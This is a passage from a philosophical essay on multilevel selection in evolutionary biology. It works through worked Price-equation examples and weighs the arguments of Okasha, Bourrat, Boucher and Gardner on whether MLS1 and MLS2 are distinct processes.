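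Bourrat's remedy is a hierarchical linear model, which adds a factor that can differ between collectives, such as how varied their members are. In the version he develops, this factor raises or lowers the fitness of all members of a collective equally, so it cannot explain his own example, where black particles do better in the second collective and white particles do worse. To explain that, the model must let the effect of a particle's colour differ between collectives. He mentions a second version that allows this but does not develop it. His objection to contextual analysis still stands, because the average shade of a collective leaves out something that affects its members.

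Thies and Watson (2019), in *Identifying causes of social evolution*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how a trait affects its bearer. They imagine nests of chicks that beg for worms. A louder chick gets more worms, but a noisy nest is more likely to attract a cat. If the worms a chick gets depend only on its own begging, a loud nest may receive six worms and a quiet one three. Contextual analysis is then the right method. But if the parents bring three worms to every nest and the chicks compete for them, begging matters only relative to the rest of the nest. In that case the Price method is right, because it amounts to writing fitness as

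w = b₁(z − Z) + (b₁ + b₂)Z,

with the individual's advantage measured from the group's average. An experimenter could find out which assumption holds by keeping the cats away. In the first case, the begging of its nest-mates would no longer affect a chick's fitness. In the second it still would, because they would still be taking its worms.

This explains both difficulties. A deer's speed helps it whatever its companions are like, so contextual analysis suits the deer, while the Price method suits competition for a fixed supply of food. It also fits Okasha and Otsuka's more general argument, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only given assumptions about the causes at work. But removing the cats doesn't settle whether competition inside the nest is an individual effect or a group effect. Thies and Watson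 count it as an individual effect. Someone who agrees with Goodnight could accept the experiment's result and still say that noisy nest-mates are part of a chick's group, so their effect on its meals is a group effect. That disagreement is about what to call a mechanism both sides accept. Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, concludes that in some of the cases raised against contextual analysis there is no determinate answer to how much of the total effect was due to group selection.

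Soft selection also occurs inside organisms if one treats an organism as a group of two gene copies. Suppose that organisms of every genotype have equally many offspring, but one variant of a gene, like the t gene of house mice, gets into more than its share of the sperm. Even so, contextual analysis yields an effect of the organism's genotype. Bourrat answers that genes and organisms belong to different hierarchies with different units of fitness, which makes this a case of MLS2. This seems too quick, because each offspring receives exactly one of a parent's two copies. The number of gene copies an organism passes on is therefore always proportional to its number of offspring, and nothing rules out an MLS1 description.

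### Two equations for MLS2

MLS2 requires no new mathematics. One applies the single-level Price equation twice, once to the collectives and once to the particles:

C̄ΔZ̄ = Cov(C, Z) + E(CΔZ)

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

C is a collective's fitness2, and ΔZ is the difference between a collective's character and the average character of its offspring collectives. The mean Z̄ weights every collective equally, however many particles it contains.

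In the example of X and Y, X left 40 offspring particles in two collectives and Y left 30 in three. Let the character be 1 for X's type and 0 for Y's. Offspring always have their parent's type, so both transmission terms are zero. Among collectives, the mean of offspring number times character is 1 and the product of their means is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the covariance is −0.25. Dividing by the mean of 2.5 offspring collectives gives −0.10, the fall in X's type from 50 to 40 per cent of collectives. Among particles, X's members leave four offspring each and Y's leave three, so the covariance is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25. Dividing by the mean of 3.5 offspring particles gives about 0.07, the rise in X's type from 50 to 57 per cent of particles.

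The figures −0.25 and +0.25 are in different units, one in offspring collectives and the other in offspring particles, so they cannot be added to show that selection at the two levels cancels out. Their equal size is a coincidence. The two terms of the multilevel Price equation can be added because they are parts of one change in one population, but each MLS2 equation is a complete description of change in a separate population.

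"Selection between collectives" can have opposite signs in MLS1 and MLS2. The members of X are all alike, as are the members of Y, so there is no covariance within either. The whole +0.25 is therefore in the between-collective term of the multilevel Price equation, where selection favours X. In the MLS2 equation for collectives, selection favours Y.

Contextual analysis does not apply to MLS2 because it explains the fitness of individual particles. Each particle in Y has its own number of offspring particles, which one can regress on the particle's character and on Y's. Those data do not include the three collectives that Y founded, because they are offspring of Y as a whole. Okasha notes that the multilevel Price equation has the same restriction, since its W is an average over particles. Earnshaw nevertheless considers the Price approach the appropriate one for MLS2 but rejects it for MLS1,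 where he presents further cases that it gets wrong.

By-products remain a problem in MLS2. The covariance of −0.25 shows that Y's type founded more collectives, but not whether the character contributed to this. A biologist could imitate contextual analysis by using collectives as the data points and predicting C from both the collective's character and the average fitness of its particles. If the character still predicted C with particle fitness held constant, the covariance could not be merely a by-product of particle fitness. For extinct species, however, data on particle fitness are almost always missing.

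## The case that the two kinds are two processes

In his 2006 book, Okasha went beyond Damuth and Heisler by claiming that "MLS1 and MLS2 are causal processes which either do or do not occur". Waters (2010), in *Okasha's Unintended Argument for Toolbox Theorizing*, objected that Okasha picks whichever approach suits the problem in the book. Okasha replied that the difference is factual. If he is right, whether selection favours one kind of ant colony over another is as much a matter of fact as whether it favours dark moths over pale ones.

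### Why a count of particles is not enough

Conventionalism is most plausible for models of altruism. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith built a model of organisms that live in groups and wrote down its fitnesses in two ways. In one version, only organisms have fitnesses, which depend on the group each organism lives in. In the other, groups have fitnesses too. They proved that either set of fitnesses can be calculated from the other.

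The earlier example of altruists shows roughly how this works. The first group, with eight altruists and two selfish members, left 52 offspring, of which 40 were altruists. Somebody who knew only these totals could work out that the altruists left 5 offspring each (40 ÷ 8) and the selfish members left 6 each (12 ÷ 2). Okasha warns that this does not prove conventionalism even for such models, because perhaps only one of the two descriptions matches the causes. But he thinks Kerr and Godfrey-Smith make "a strong case" for it.

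The calculation works only if a group's fitness is the average (or total) fitness of its members. Collective Y's ten particles left three offspring each, but we can't infer from this that Y founded three new collectives, since 30 particles could make up one collective, three, or thirty. A biologist could work out the number by recording which offspring went into which collective, but this would add information about how collectives form, so the description would no longer be in terms of particles alone.

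Okasha's main argument against conventionalism about MLS2 is that a list of every ant and its offspring leaves out what the biologist wants to explain, such as why colonies with a soldier caste have become more common. Conventionalism therefore remains an option only for MLS1, where descriptions in terms of groups and individuals are interchangeable. Okasha also denies that species selection is simply group selection one level up, because biologists count organisms in models of altruism and species in models of species selection.

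Okasha also draws on the history of life to argue that MLS1 and MLS2 are distinct processes. In an evolutionary transition in individuality, formerly independent organisms become parts of a new kind of individual, as single cells did when multicellular organisms evolved. On his reconstruction, the cells first cooperate in loose groups, and a group's fitness is just the average fitness of its cells. Later the groups reproduce as groups, but the number of new groups each one produces still depends entirely on how well its cells do. Eventually that dependence disappears. MLS1 thus comes before MLS2, which is hard to explain if they are only two ways of looking at an unchanging situation.

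### Herds that multiply because their members do

The two kinds are two processes only if something is at work among the collectives that is not already at work among the particles. Showing that they count different things is not enough, because a single election produces both a count of votes and a count of seats, and the party with more votes can win fewer seats.

Okasha's discussion of cross-level by-products raises this problem for MLS2. Boucher (2023), in *An argument for global realism about the units of selection*, points out that it also undermines Okasha's claim that nobody can redescribe MLS2 at a lower level. In the earlier example of two herds of ten deer, fast deer leave four fawns and slow ones two. We can now suppose that fawns take after their parents, stay with the other fawns of their herd, and form new herds of ten.

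| | Fast deer before | Fawns | Fast fawns | New herds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First herd | 8 of 10 (80%) | 36 | 32 (89%) | 3.6 |
| Second herd | 2 of 10 (20%) | 24 | 8 (33%) | 2.4 |

The herds differ in character and in fitness2, and the new herds resemble their parent herds, so the MLS2 equation for herds has a positive selection term, the covariance of 0.18. (The Price method gave the same figure for selection between herds, for the same reason.) But the first herd founds more herds only because more of its members escape from wolves.

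Palaeontologists call the corresponding pattern among species "species sorting". The term covers any difference in how often species split or die out, whatever the cause, while "species selection" implies that the cause acts on the species themselves. Vrba's squirrels are a case of sorting without selection, because the extinction of the red species was just the sum of many separate deaths. Boucher uses "sorting" in the same way for collectives of any kind. He concludes that in such cases the causes must be described in terms of particles. The number of fawns determines the number of new herds, although the two are different quantities.

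To close this gap, Boucher adds a causal requirement. On his account, selection acts at a level if

1. the entities at that level vary heritably in fitness2, and
2. the entities' own character causes the differences in fitness2.

The deer herds meet the first condition but not the second. The conditions apply to genes and organisms as well as to colonies and species, since a gene also has a fitness2, the number of copies it leaves. Together, the two conditions are meant to be sufficient for selection at a level. Boucher also argues that they are necessary, which would settle the status of MLS1, but the case against conventionalism about MLS2 does not depend on their being necessary.

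### Small horses and large horses

In the deer example, herds succeed when their members do. This is not so in Boucher's main example of species selection, which draws on work by Todd Grantham. It compares a small-bodied species of horse with a large-bodied one. Within each species, larger horses do better. The large-bodied species also contributes more horses to later generations, so it has the higher fitness1. But the small-bodied species splits more often, so it has the higher fitness2.

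Suppose that the two species each begin with a million horses and that daughter species then replace both.

| | Small-bodied species | Large-bodied species |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight at the start | 100 kg | 300 kg |
| Average weight in the daughter species | 110 kg | 310 kg |
| Number of daughter species | 4 | 2 |
| Horses in the daughter species | 1 million | 3 million |

The average horse's weight rises from 200 to 260 kg, but the average species' weight falls from 200 to about 177 kg because four of the six daughter species are small-bodied. In the MLS2 equation for species, after dividing by the mean of three daughter species per parent species, the selection term is −33 kg and the transmission term is +10 kg. Selection among the horses within each species appears only in the transmission term, as a tendency of daughter species to be heavier than their parent species.

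Fitter individuals explained the deer case, but they cannot explain why the small-bodied horse species has more daughter species, because its horses are less fit. Boucher says that such opposition between levels is sufficient but not necessary for selection at the higher level, since selection at both levels could also act in the same direction. He adds that whether anything like this has happened among real horses is an empirical question.

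Opposition between levels seems weaker evidence than this suggests. The small-bodied species might live on a chain of islands, where populations of any animal would easily become separated. It would then split more often than the other species even though its horses' size played no part. Boucher avoids the problem by stipulating that small average size is the cause. A palaeontologist who found the pattern in the fossil record would have to show that it is, perhaps by comparing many pairs of related species to see whether the smaller-bodied one splits more often on both islands and continents.

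The stipulation also leaves room for dispute over whose character is the cause. Small horses might, for example, roam shorter distances, so that a river could cut one population off from the rest. Each horse's size then helps explain why the species splits, and a defender of the weaker version of Vrba's effect hypothesis would call the trend an effect of a character of organisms. Boucher's test gives a different answer because it concerns fitness. Short journeys lead to new species by isolating populations, not by giving the horses more foals, so the species' fitness2 does not reduce to the fitness of the horses.

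### Emergent characters or irreducible fitness

Average body size is an aggregate character, so by Vrba's original standard the horses would not be a case of species selection. Her standard is intuitive because an average seems to be a summary of many organisms rather than a trait of the species. If it correlates with the species' success, one suspects that the organisms are responsible. Vrba's examples of emergent characters include the separation between populations, a species' characteristic population size, and the nature of its periphery.

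Okasha objects that Vrba characterises emergence in several ways that are not equivalent. He also objects that emergent characters supervene on the organisms just as aggregate ones do; that is, neither kind can differ unless the organisms or the relations between them differ. For instance, how widely a species' populations are separated depends on how far its members disperse. If dependence on organisms prevents average size from being a cause at the species level, it ought to prevent separation from being one too, so Vrba needs some further reason to treat them differently.

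Lloyd and Gould (1993), in *Species selection on variability*, also object that requiring emergent characters seems to exclude the most potent evolutionary property that populations have, their variability. A species' variability is an aggregate character, since one calculates it from measurements of the members, but it is an unusual one because no single organism has it. A species in which some members tolerate drought and others tolerate cold might survive either, while a uniform species survives only one of them. In any one drought, the varied species survives only because its drought-tolerant members do. But over a long run of droughts and cold spells, different members survive each time, and the species persists because it is varied.

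Lloyd and Gould trace the requirement to a search for adaptations of species. This would explain its appeal, since someone looking for the species-level counterpart of an eye or a wing would hardly be satisfied with an average. But selection among species does not require adaptations of species, as Damuth and Heisler's treatment already implied.

Lloyd, Gould, Okasha and Boucher all hold that species selection can act on any sort of character, as long as the character affects the species' fitness and this fitness does not reduce to the fitness of the organisms. Palaeobiologists call this the "emergent fitness" perspective. *Levels of selection and macroevolution in organisms, colonies, and species* applies it to volvocine algae, a group with both single-celled and many-celled members, and to bryozoans, small aquatic animals that live in colonies.

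Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, also explain why the difference between the two standards matters more for species than for organisms. An organism's parts are too tightly integrated to have much opportunity to compete or to reproduce at different rates. A species does not restrict its members in this way, so selection among organisms keeps producing features of the species. Most of these features did not evolve for the good of the species, but some of them affect how often it splits or dies out. Vrba's standard would exclude many of them as aggregate characters, even though they may be the main source of differences in fitness among species.

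Boucher points out that the case against thoroughgoing conventionalism could hold on either standard. Most of the traits that affect an organism's fitness are plausibly emergent, so organisms would probably pass Vrba's test too. He still prefers the more permissive standard, partly because an argument that relied on Vrba's would fail if no character at any level turned out to be emergent. This seems right, although "irreducible" needs explaining almost as much as "emergent" did. Fitness2 is always defined independently of the fitness of particles, but it is disputed whether the fitness of particles nevertheless determines it.

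### Ant colonies and bodies

Horse species are a risky basis for a general conclusion, because few biologists think species selection is important. Damuth doubted that a whole species faces any common selection pressure, and Okasha adds that species lack the division of labour found in cells, organisms and insect colonies. Boucher therefore relies mainly on ant colonies and multicellular organisms.

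Kim Sterelny argued in 1996 that the evolution of highly organised insect colonies is group selection that no description of individual ants can replace, because such colonies are nearly as cohesive as organisms, with comparable specialisation among their parts, and because a colony's fitness can vary independently of the fitness of its ants. A sterile worker leaves no offspring whether she forages well or badly, but her foraging affects how many new colonies her colony founds. The colony's fitness therefore cannot be an average of the fitness of ants like her.

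The claim of independence needs a qualification, because an ant queen's reproductive success rises and falls with her colony's. When a colony founds many new colonies, many of its queen's daughters have become queens. The direction of causation still supports Sterelny's conclusion, because the queen's success results from the colony's rather than causing it. She has many successful daughters because the workers forage, defend the nest and feed the young in a coordinated way, and this organisation is a character of the colony. Better-organised colonies would therefore satisfy Boucher's second condition even though their fitness is not fully independent of every ant's.

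Kin selection is another way to describe the same colonies. Workers help relatives who carry copies of the workers' genes, so one can explain sterility by counting genes. Okasha replies to such arguments by distinguishing the gene's perspective from the process of selection among genes. Selection at any level usually changes gene frequencies, so one can always take the gene's perspective, but it doesn't show where selection acts. Selection among genes occurs only when the genes within one organism differ in fitness, as when the t gene of house mice gets into most of a male's sperm. If all the genes in an organism do equally well, the selection must be happening at a higher level.

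Boucher finds organisms the most convincing case. He relies on the biologist Richard Michod, who studied how groups of cells became individuals and argued that this requires fitness to pass from the cells to the group. This can happen only if the group evolves ways to limit competition between its cells. Otherwise, cells that divide at the group's expense would take over. Animal bodies have largely achieved this, but their cells still compete. This competition is useful in the immune response, but in cancer a line of cells multiplies while shortening the animal's life.

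A thoroughgoing conventionalist has to deny that there is a fact about the level of selection even in Bourrat's example of striped zebras. One can count the success of zebras in copies of their cells. But if somebody could add a stripe to a zebra without changing how fast any of its cells divide, the zebra would have one more offspring and its cells would gain one more set of copies. Making its skin cells divide faster without altering the stripes would add nothing to the next generation. The stripes are a character of the whole zebra and cause its fitness2, while the success of the cells is a lower-level by-product of the zebra's success. If there were no fact about the level of selection here, the ordinary explanation of why zebras run fast would be merely one convention among others, which few biologists would accept.

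The two imaginary interventions would have different results however biologists found it convenient to describe them. This makes it difficult for a conventionalist to maintain that biologists speak of selection on zebras because it is convenient. The argument is strong against conventionalism about every level, but it is less useful for deciding hard cases. The zebra case is an easy one, since nobody has seriously proposed that zebras evolved their speed through selection among cells.

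### Where the facts stop

If Boucher's conditions are right, a question about selection among collectives breaks up into three questions that observation can in principle answer. The first is whether new collectives have identifiable parents, as ant colonies do and Wilson's temporary groups do not. The second is how closely they resemble those parents. The third is whether a collective's own character affects how many collectives it founds, which one would ideally test by changing the character while keeping the fitness of its particles the same. Biologists' interests may lead them to study different populations, but those interests do not determine whether ant colonies reproduce.

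Some cases will have no definite answer. In the middle of an evolutionary transition, groups of cells reproduce, but their fitness2 is only beginning to vary independently of the fitness of their cells. Okasha accepts that classifying selection at such a stage is indeterminate. Boucher (2020) argues in *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection* that this does not by itself establish conventionalism, because vagueness is different from freedom to choose. No exact moment separates a tadpole from a frog, but observers are still not free to decide whether a newly hatched tadpole is a frog. The level of selection can also be treated as a matter of degree, which accommodates the middle stages. In *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, Clarke considers the idea that a major transition is a change in how far selection acts at one level rather than another, and argues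 that by-products need not prevent biologists from measuring this.

The argument does not show that level questions about MLS1 are factual. Boucher thinks that facts about MLS2 give us reason to expect facts about MLS1 too, because it would be strange for "unit of selection" to refer to a real property in some cases and to a useful fiction in others. He calls the mixed view unstable and the uniform one simpler. This is not very persuasive by itself, because Okasha has a reason for treating the cases differently, namely that the individual and group descriptions are interchangeable in MLS1 but not in MLS2. Boucher's conclusion about MLS1 has to rest on his separate arguments about what groups do there.

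The argument also does not establish that fitness2 can vary while everything about the particles' fitness stays the same. The horses and the ant colonies both seem to show that it can, at least over a few generations. But whatever happens to a colony happens through its ants, and over a longer period, a colony that founds more colonies will normally have more ants among its descendants. Someone who measures the ants' fitness over that period may therefore doubt that the colony's fitness was ever independent of theirs.

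## The case that there is one process described in two ways

Okasha's critics accept that counting offspring particles is different from counting offspring collectives, but they deny that biologists who count different things are studying different processes.

### Models as tools

Okasha began his 2006 book with the claim that the Price equation reveals the fundamentals of all selection. Waters argues that the rest of the book gives good reason to abandon that claim. At critical points Okasha weighs the strengths and weaknesses of rival methods, and he sometimes favours the Price equation and sometimes contextual analysis, sometimes MLS1 and sometimes MLS2. Even the Price approach includes a family of equations that divide up the causes differently, and Waters holds that none of them is uniquely correct. He proposes treating evolutionary theory as a toolbox, so that biologists can ask which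 model suits the problem at hand without expecting one analysis to be right for every problem. Damuth and Heisler had said something close to this in 1988, when they traced the confusion to differences in people's goals.

In *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), Okasha agreed with many of his critics' points but still insisted that the difference is factual. He conceded only that our interests may determine which process we study, and therefore which models we build (passage quoted in Bourrat 2023, *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*).

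This reply is enough to block the argument from Okasha's own practice. A doctor chooses whether to examine a patient's heart or lungs according to her interests, but the patient has both. If MLS1 and MLS2 were two processes, biologists would still switch between them depending on the question they were asking, as Waters observes they do. To show that there is only one process, a critic has to show that the two counts measure the same thing.

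### Counting distant descendants

Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, tries to show that the two kinds of multilevel selection are one process by changing the definition of fitness. In his view, neither the number of daughter individuals nor the number of daughter groups is a proper measure of success, because one offspring may have much better prospects than another. He therefore weights each offspring by its reproductive value, which is its expected genetic contribution to the distant future.

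A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' reproductive values. Adding up the reproductive values of a mother group's daughter individuals therefore gives the same measure of its success as adding up those of its daughter groups, because both sums include the same individuals.

Suppose collective X has 40 offspring particles in two collectives of 20, and collective Y has 30 in three collectives of 10. If a particle's prospects do not depend on the size of its collective, each particle can be given a value of 1. X's offspring are then worth 40 and Y's are worth 30, so counting particles gives the right ranking. If food is so limited that a small collective eventually contributes as much as a large one, a particle in a collective of 20 is worth half as much as one in a collective of 10. X's offspring are then worth only 20 and Y's are still worth 30, so counting collectives gives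 the right ranking. Gardner expects both cases to be unusual where collectives vary in size, because members of large and small collectives tend to live in different social conditions and small collectives rarely match the output of large ones.

Gardner also avoids choosing between tracking types of particle and tracking types of collective. He tracks a genetic score, which is a weighted sum of the frequencies of gene variants. Any entity that contains genes has such a score. Cattle breeders give bulls one for milk yield because bulls, though they produce no milk, pass on genes that affect how much their daughters produce. Similarly, an ant can have a score for a trait that only whole colonies display. Natural selection then changes the average of this one score, however the biologist divides the population into groups.

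Even if the two kinds of multilevel selection are one process described in two ways, some descriptions may be better than others. In *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, a reply to Goodnight, Gardner complains that some studies define group selection by the multiplication and extinction of groups, and others by a group's effect on its members. He points out that these definitions often give different results for whether group selection is occurring, how strong it is and in which direction it acts. He proposes adopting the right definition, but conventionalists think no single definition is right.

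Gardner's two sums agree because he has replaced both of the original counts. He gives each daughter collective a weight that depends on its members' prospects, so he is no longer counting collectives. This may be the right way to measure which genes will be common in the distant future, but it does not help a palaeontologist explain the number of antelope species.

### Bourrat's derivation

Bourrat's argument, which does not depend on genes, starts from supervenience, the dependence of a collective on its particles and the relations between them. He concludes that some mapping must exist from the fitness of the particles to the fitness of the collective. For fitness1 the mapping is an average, and for fitness2 it is also simple if one knows the size of the new collectives. When nobody can say how particle and collective fitness are related, either they are unrelated or the relation is unknown.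 Bourrat rejects the first option as incompatible with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He therefore thinks MLS2 appears to involve a separate kind of fitness only because biologists don't know enough about the particles.

He supports this by deriving the MLS1 equation from the MLS2 equation for collectives. Let Fₖ be the relative fitness2 of collective k, which is its number of offspring collectives divided by the average number. The MLS2 equation is then

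ΔZ̄ = Cov(Fₖ, Zₖ) + E(FₖΔZₖ).

Let ω be a particle's relative fitness as an MLS1 study would measure it, and Ωₖ the average of ω in collective k. Bourrat supposes that each particle also has a true relative fitness f, and that the average of f in a collective is Fₖ. The measured fitness differs from the true one by an error d:

f = ω + d, and therefore Fₖ = Ωₖ + Dₖ,

where Dₖ is the average error in the collective.

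The transmission term still refers only to collectives. But if particles copy themselves exactly, and collectives contain nothing else, then offspring collectives can differ from their parent only because some of its particles left more offspring than others. The offspring's average character is the mean of fz in the parent collective, divided by Fₖ. Subtracting Zₖ gives

ΔZₖ = Covₖ(f, z) / Fₖ.

So the transmission term E(FₖΔZₖ) equals E[Covₖ(f, z)]. Replace F by Ω + D and f by ω + d, and the whole equation becomes

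ΔZ̄ = Cov(Ωₖ, Zₖ) + E[Covₖ(ω, z)] + Cov(Dₖ, Zₖ) + E[Covₖ(d, z)].

The first two terms are the multilevel Price equation, which belongs to MLS1. The other two come from the errors and vanish if there are none. (Bourrat's own version has four error terms, because he omits the division by Fₖ. That would be correct if f were relative to the average in the particle's own collective, but he defines it relative to the whole population. The correction makes his result simpler and leaves his argument as it was.)

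The derivation also works in reverse. The MLS1 equation with the true fitnesses becomes the MLS2 equation when everything that happens inside each collective is combined into ΔZₖ. Bourrat therefore considers neither equation superior. The MLS1 equation keeps more detail if particles copy themselves imperfectly, because it can separate the effect of imperfect copying from that of selection inside the collective. Only the MLS2 equation can be used when the mapping is unknown.

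In the X and Y example, relative fitness2 is 0.8 for X and 1.2 for Y, while relative fitness1 is about 1.14 for X and 0.86 for Y. The errors are therefore −0.34 and +0.34. The members of each collective are alike, so both within-collective terms are zero. The MLS1 part is +0.07 and the error part is −0.17, which add up to −0.10, the change in the frequency of X's type among collectives.

So the "error" is more than twice as large as the quantity it is supposed to correct, and it has the opposite sign. The counts of 40, 30, two and three are exact, so nothing has been mismeasured. Bourrat assumes that the errors are unrelated to measured fitness. His algebra doesn't need this assumption, and it is false in the example, since the collective with the higher measured fitness has the negative error.

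The derivation cannot by itself establish that there is only one process, because any number equals any other number plus the difference between them. One could write a party's share of seats as its share of votes plus an error, but that would not make seats an estimate of votes. Bourrat also needs the premise that both counts estimate a single quantity, which he takes to be long-term evolutionary success.

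### Why the counts agree in the long run

There is a short proof that supports this premise for collectives that cannot grow beyond a certain size. Take a type that starts as one collective of s₀ particles. After T generations it has C collectives with an average of s particles each, which makes N = C × s particles in total. Divide both sides by s₀, take logarithms and divide by T:

(1/T) ln(N/s₀) = (1/T) ln C + (1/T) ln(s/s₀).

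The left side is the average growth rate of the particles per generation, and the first term on the right is the average growth rate of the collectives. If every collective has between one and M particles, the ratio s/s₀ lies between 1/M and M, so the size of the last term is at most (ln M)/T. This limit shrinks towards zero as T increases, so the two growth rates converge. For example, if collectives can have up to a million particles, the rates differ by at most about 0.014 per generation after 1,000 generations.

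Real populations don't grow forever, but a similar argument applies to two types that compete for limited space. A type that has no particles left has no collectives left either. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, uses this to argue that the opposing view has an absurd consequence. If selection among particles were fully independent of selection among collectives, altruistic particles could take over a population while the collectives they make up died out.

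The proof does not cover types that coexist. If X's type settled at two collectives of 20 particles each, and Y's at three collectives of 10, X's type would have 57 per cent of the particles but 40 per cent of the collectives for as long as that lasted.

The original X and Y could not go on as they began. Y's collectives have 10 particles in every generation, but X's doubled from 10 to 20. If X's collectives kept doubling in size, each would have more than ten billion particles after 30 generations. Suppose that a collective can't exceed 160 particles, which X's reach after four generations. From then on, X's type can no longer quadruple its particles while only doubling its collectives, so either the collectives must start to quadruple too or the particles can only double.

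| | Collectives | Particles |
|---|---|---|
| X's type after 4 generations | 16 | 2,560 |
| Y's type after 4 generations | 81 | 810 |
| X's type after 10 generations, if its particles keep quadrupling | 65,536 | 10,485,760 |
| X's type after 10 generations, if its collectives keep doubling | 1,024 | 163,840 |
| Y's type after 10 generations | 59,049 | 590,490 |

After four generations the two counts still disagree. After ten they agree, but whether X's or Y's type leads depends on what happened when X's collectives reached their limit. So the proof shows that the counts will eventually agree, but not that either early count reliably predicts which type will lead.

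The proof also explains why counterexamples are hard to construct. In the blog post *Pierrick Bourrat on levels, time, and fitness, part 2*, a biologist describes looking for a mutation that would spread among colonies of algae while declining among their cells, or the reverse. In one attempt, each cell of a four-cell colony founds a new colony of four, but in the mutant only two of the four cells reproduce. An ordinary colony leaves four daughter colonies with 16 cells in total, and a mutant colony leaves two with eight, so the mutation halves success on both counts. A mutation that halved the number of cells in a colony gave the same result. The biologist had expected to find a counterexample easily, and became less sure that the two fitnesses could ever diverge, but didn't rule it out. These attempts were bound to fail because each type of colony kept the same size from one generation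 to the next. When s doesn't change, N and C grow by the same factor in every generation, not just in the long run.

### Species as an exception

Bourrat allows that the two fitnesses can be independent if collectives have no upper limit on their size and being small does not cause them to leave fewer offspring collectives. He thinks both conditions are implausible for most organisms, because parents that produce many small offspring usually produce lower-quality ones. Species are the most likely exception. A species exists as long as it has some members, and there is no particular number it ought to have. One species might therefore split less often than another but accumulate more members, so that its success in members is independent of its success in daughter species. Bourrat accepts that this would make the difference between the two kinds of fitness a factual one. But he adds that species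 with few members may be more likely to die out and less likely to split, which would link the two again. He leaves this empirical question open.

The invented horse species show how long such an exception could last. The small-bodied species started with a million horses and left four daughter species with a million horses between them. If the number of species quadrupled each round while the number of horses stayed the same, there would be about a thousand horses per species after five rounds and less than one after ten, so this could not continue. The large-bodied species could not go on as it began either, because the Earth can feed only so many horses.

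So the proof applies even to species, since they have a maximum size, but that maximum is so high that the long run may be very long. If each round of splitting took a million years, small-bodied species could make up a growing share of species, while their members made up a shrinking share of horses, for five million years before their numbers became precarious. A palaeontologist who studied those five million years would have a real trend to explain, and knowing that it must eventually end would not help explain it.

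### Dependence on particles without selection among them

Okasha had considered and rejected the argument from supervenience in 2006. He accepts that everything about a collective depends on its particles, but denies that it must depend on their fitness. A colony may do well because of where its ants are, how they communicate and which of them guard the nest, and none of these is a difference in how many offspring the ants leave. In that case, selection among colonies depends on a process among the ants that is not itself selection.

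The first generation of X and Y supports Okasha on this point. Y founded three collectives because its offspring settled in three places, which is a fact about the particles but not about their fitness. Supervenience alone therefore does not give Bourrat the mapping he wants from the *fitness* of the particles to the fitness of the collective. The limit on size does link the two, but only over many generations.

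Bourrat and Okasha's disagreement about processes depends largely on how fitness is defined. Okasha thinks a collective's fitness could stay the same while the fitness of one of its particles changed, because the fitness of an organism like a human being does not depend on its number of cells. Bourrat replies that fitness is an entity's expected long-run growth rate, and that over the long run the fitnesses of a collective and its particles must change together. He grants that Okasha's argument would be valid if fitness were not a long-run property.

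Bourrat insists on the long run because comparisons over different periods can create an apparent conflict. The blog post describes a case he discussed in 2015. Asexual females have only daughters, while half the offspring of sexual females are sons, who bear no young. Asexual organisms therefore multiply faster while conditions are stable. Sexual species adapt faster when conditions change, so they last longer. Okasha had treated this as selection among organisms in one direction and selection among species in the other. Bourrat objects that biologists have measured the organisms over a generation or so and the species over perhaps millions of years. Over the longer period, sexual organisms also leave more descendants.

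A fair comparison needs a common period, but if that period is always the long one, the comparison misses some selection, as an exchange about cancer illustrates. The cells of a tumour multiply faster than their neighbours, but they normally die with the body. In 2015 Gardner concluded that their reproductive value is zero, and that their spread is therefore not selection in the strict sense of his theory. Okasha objected that cancer researchers explain tumours by competition between different lines of cells within one body. He added that most species die out without leaving daughter species, yet selection clearly acts on their members while they last. In *Multilevel Selection and Cancer* (2024), Gardner answered that competition inside a tumour or a doomed species does count as selection, although it contributes nothing to the overall action of natural selection in the wider population.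 Okasha found this impossible to reconcile with Gardner's 2015 position.

Gardner's later position is more plausible, and it weakens the case for a single process. If selection can occur among cells that leave no descendants in the distant future, then a difference in short-run success is enough for selection. The same should hold for collectives. In their first generation, selection would then favour X's type among particles and Y's type among collectives, whatever happened later.

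Even if the two counts agreed completely, that would not show whether the particles' success explains the collectives' success or, as with the ant queen and her colony, the collectives' success explains the particles'. This is because a proof about growth rates holds in both cases.

Bourrat recommends a separate measure of fitness for each stage of an evolutionary transition in individuality, because he does not think a single long-run figure can explain the origin of new kinds of individual. Cells that specialise in reproduction do well inside a multicellular body, but would lose to ordinary cells in a world of single-celled organisms. A measure that gave the highest fitness to the eventual winners would wrongly predict that they could have won at the start. In the first stage, the ordinary measure of cell fitness is accurate and the error terms are zero. In the second, the error terms are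 negligible. By the third, the ordinary measure no longer predicts what will happen, partly because the cells live in a different environment. When cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* form a collective, for example, a cell that ends up in the stalk leaves no descendants, while an identical cell in the fruiting body may leave many.

Okasha described this sequence as a change from one process to another. Bourrat sees it as a change in which description biologists can use, because the particle-level description becomes too complicated to work out. His account is coherent, but it needs each stage to last long enough for the long-run argument to apply within it. If a stage ends while the size of the groups is still changing, counting cells and counting groups may give conflicting results over that stage.

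### Functional units

Bourrat opposes the two-process view, but he is a realist about levels, not a conventionalist. In *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, he identifies the genuine levels by means of functional units. The basic idea is to compare what particles do together with what they do separately. Bacteria in a biofilm, a layer of cells embedded in material that they secrete, resist antibiotics better than the same cells would on their own, so adding up the resistance of the separate cells would give too low a figure for the biofilm. By contrast, if the deer in a herd don't affect each other's running, their average speed is the same whether you time them together or one at a time, so for speed the herd is just a way of grouping deer.

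Interaction is necessary for a functional unit but not sufficient. If an ant colony were divided by a line through its middle, the ants within each half would still interact a great deal, but neither half would be a functional unit. The interactions must also give the collective boundaries that do not depend on the observer. This requirement is stricter than a nonzero group term in contextual analysis, which could appear even for arbitrarily drawn groups if all members of the population influence their neighbours.

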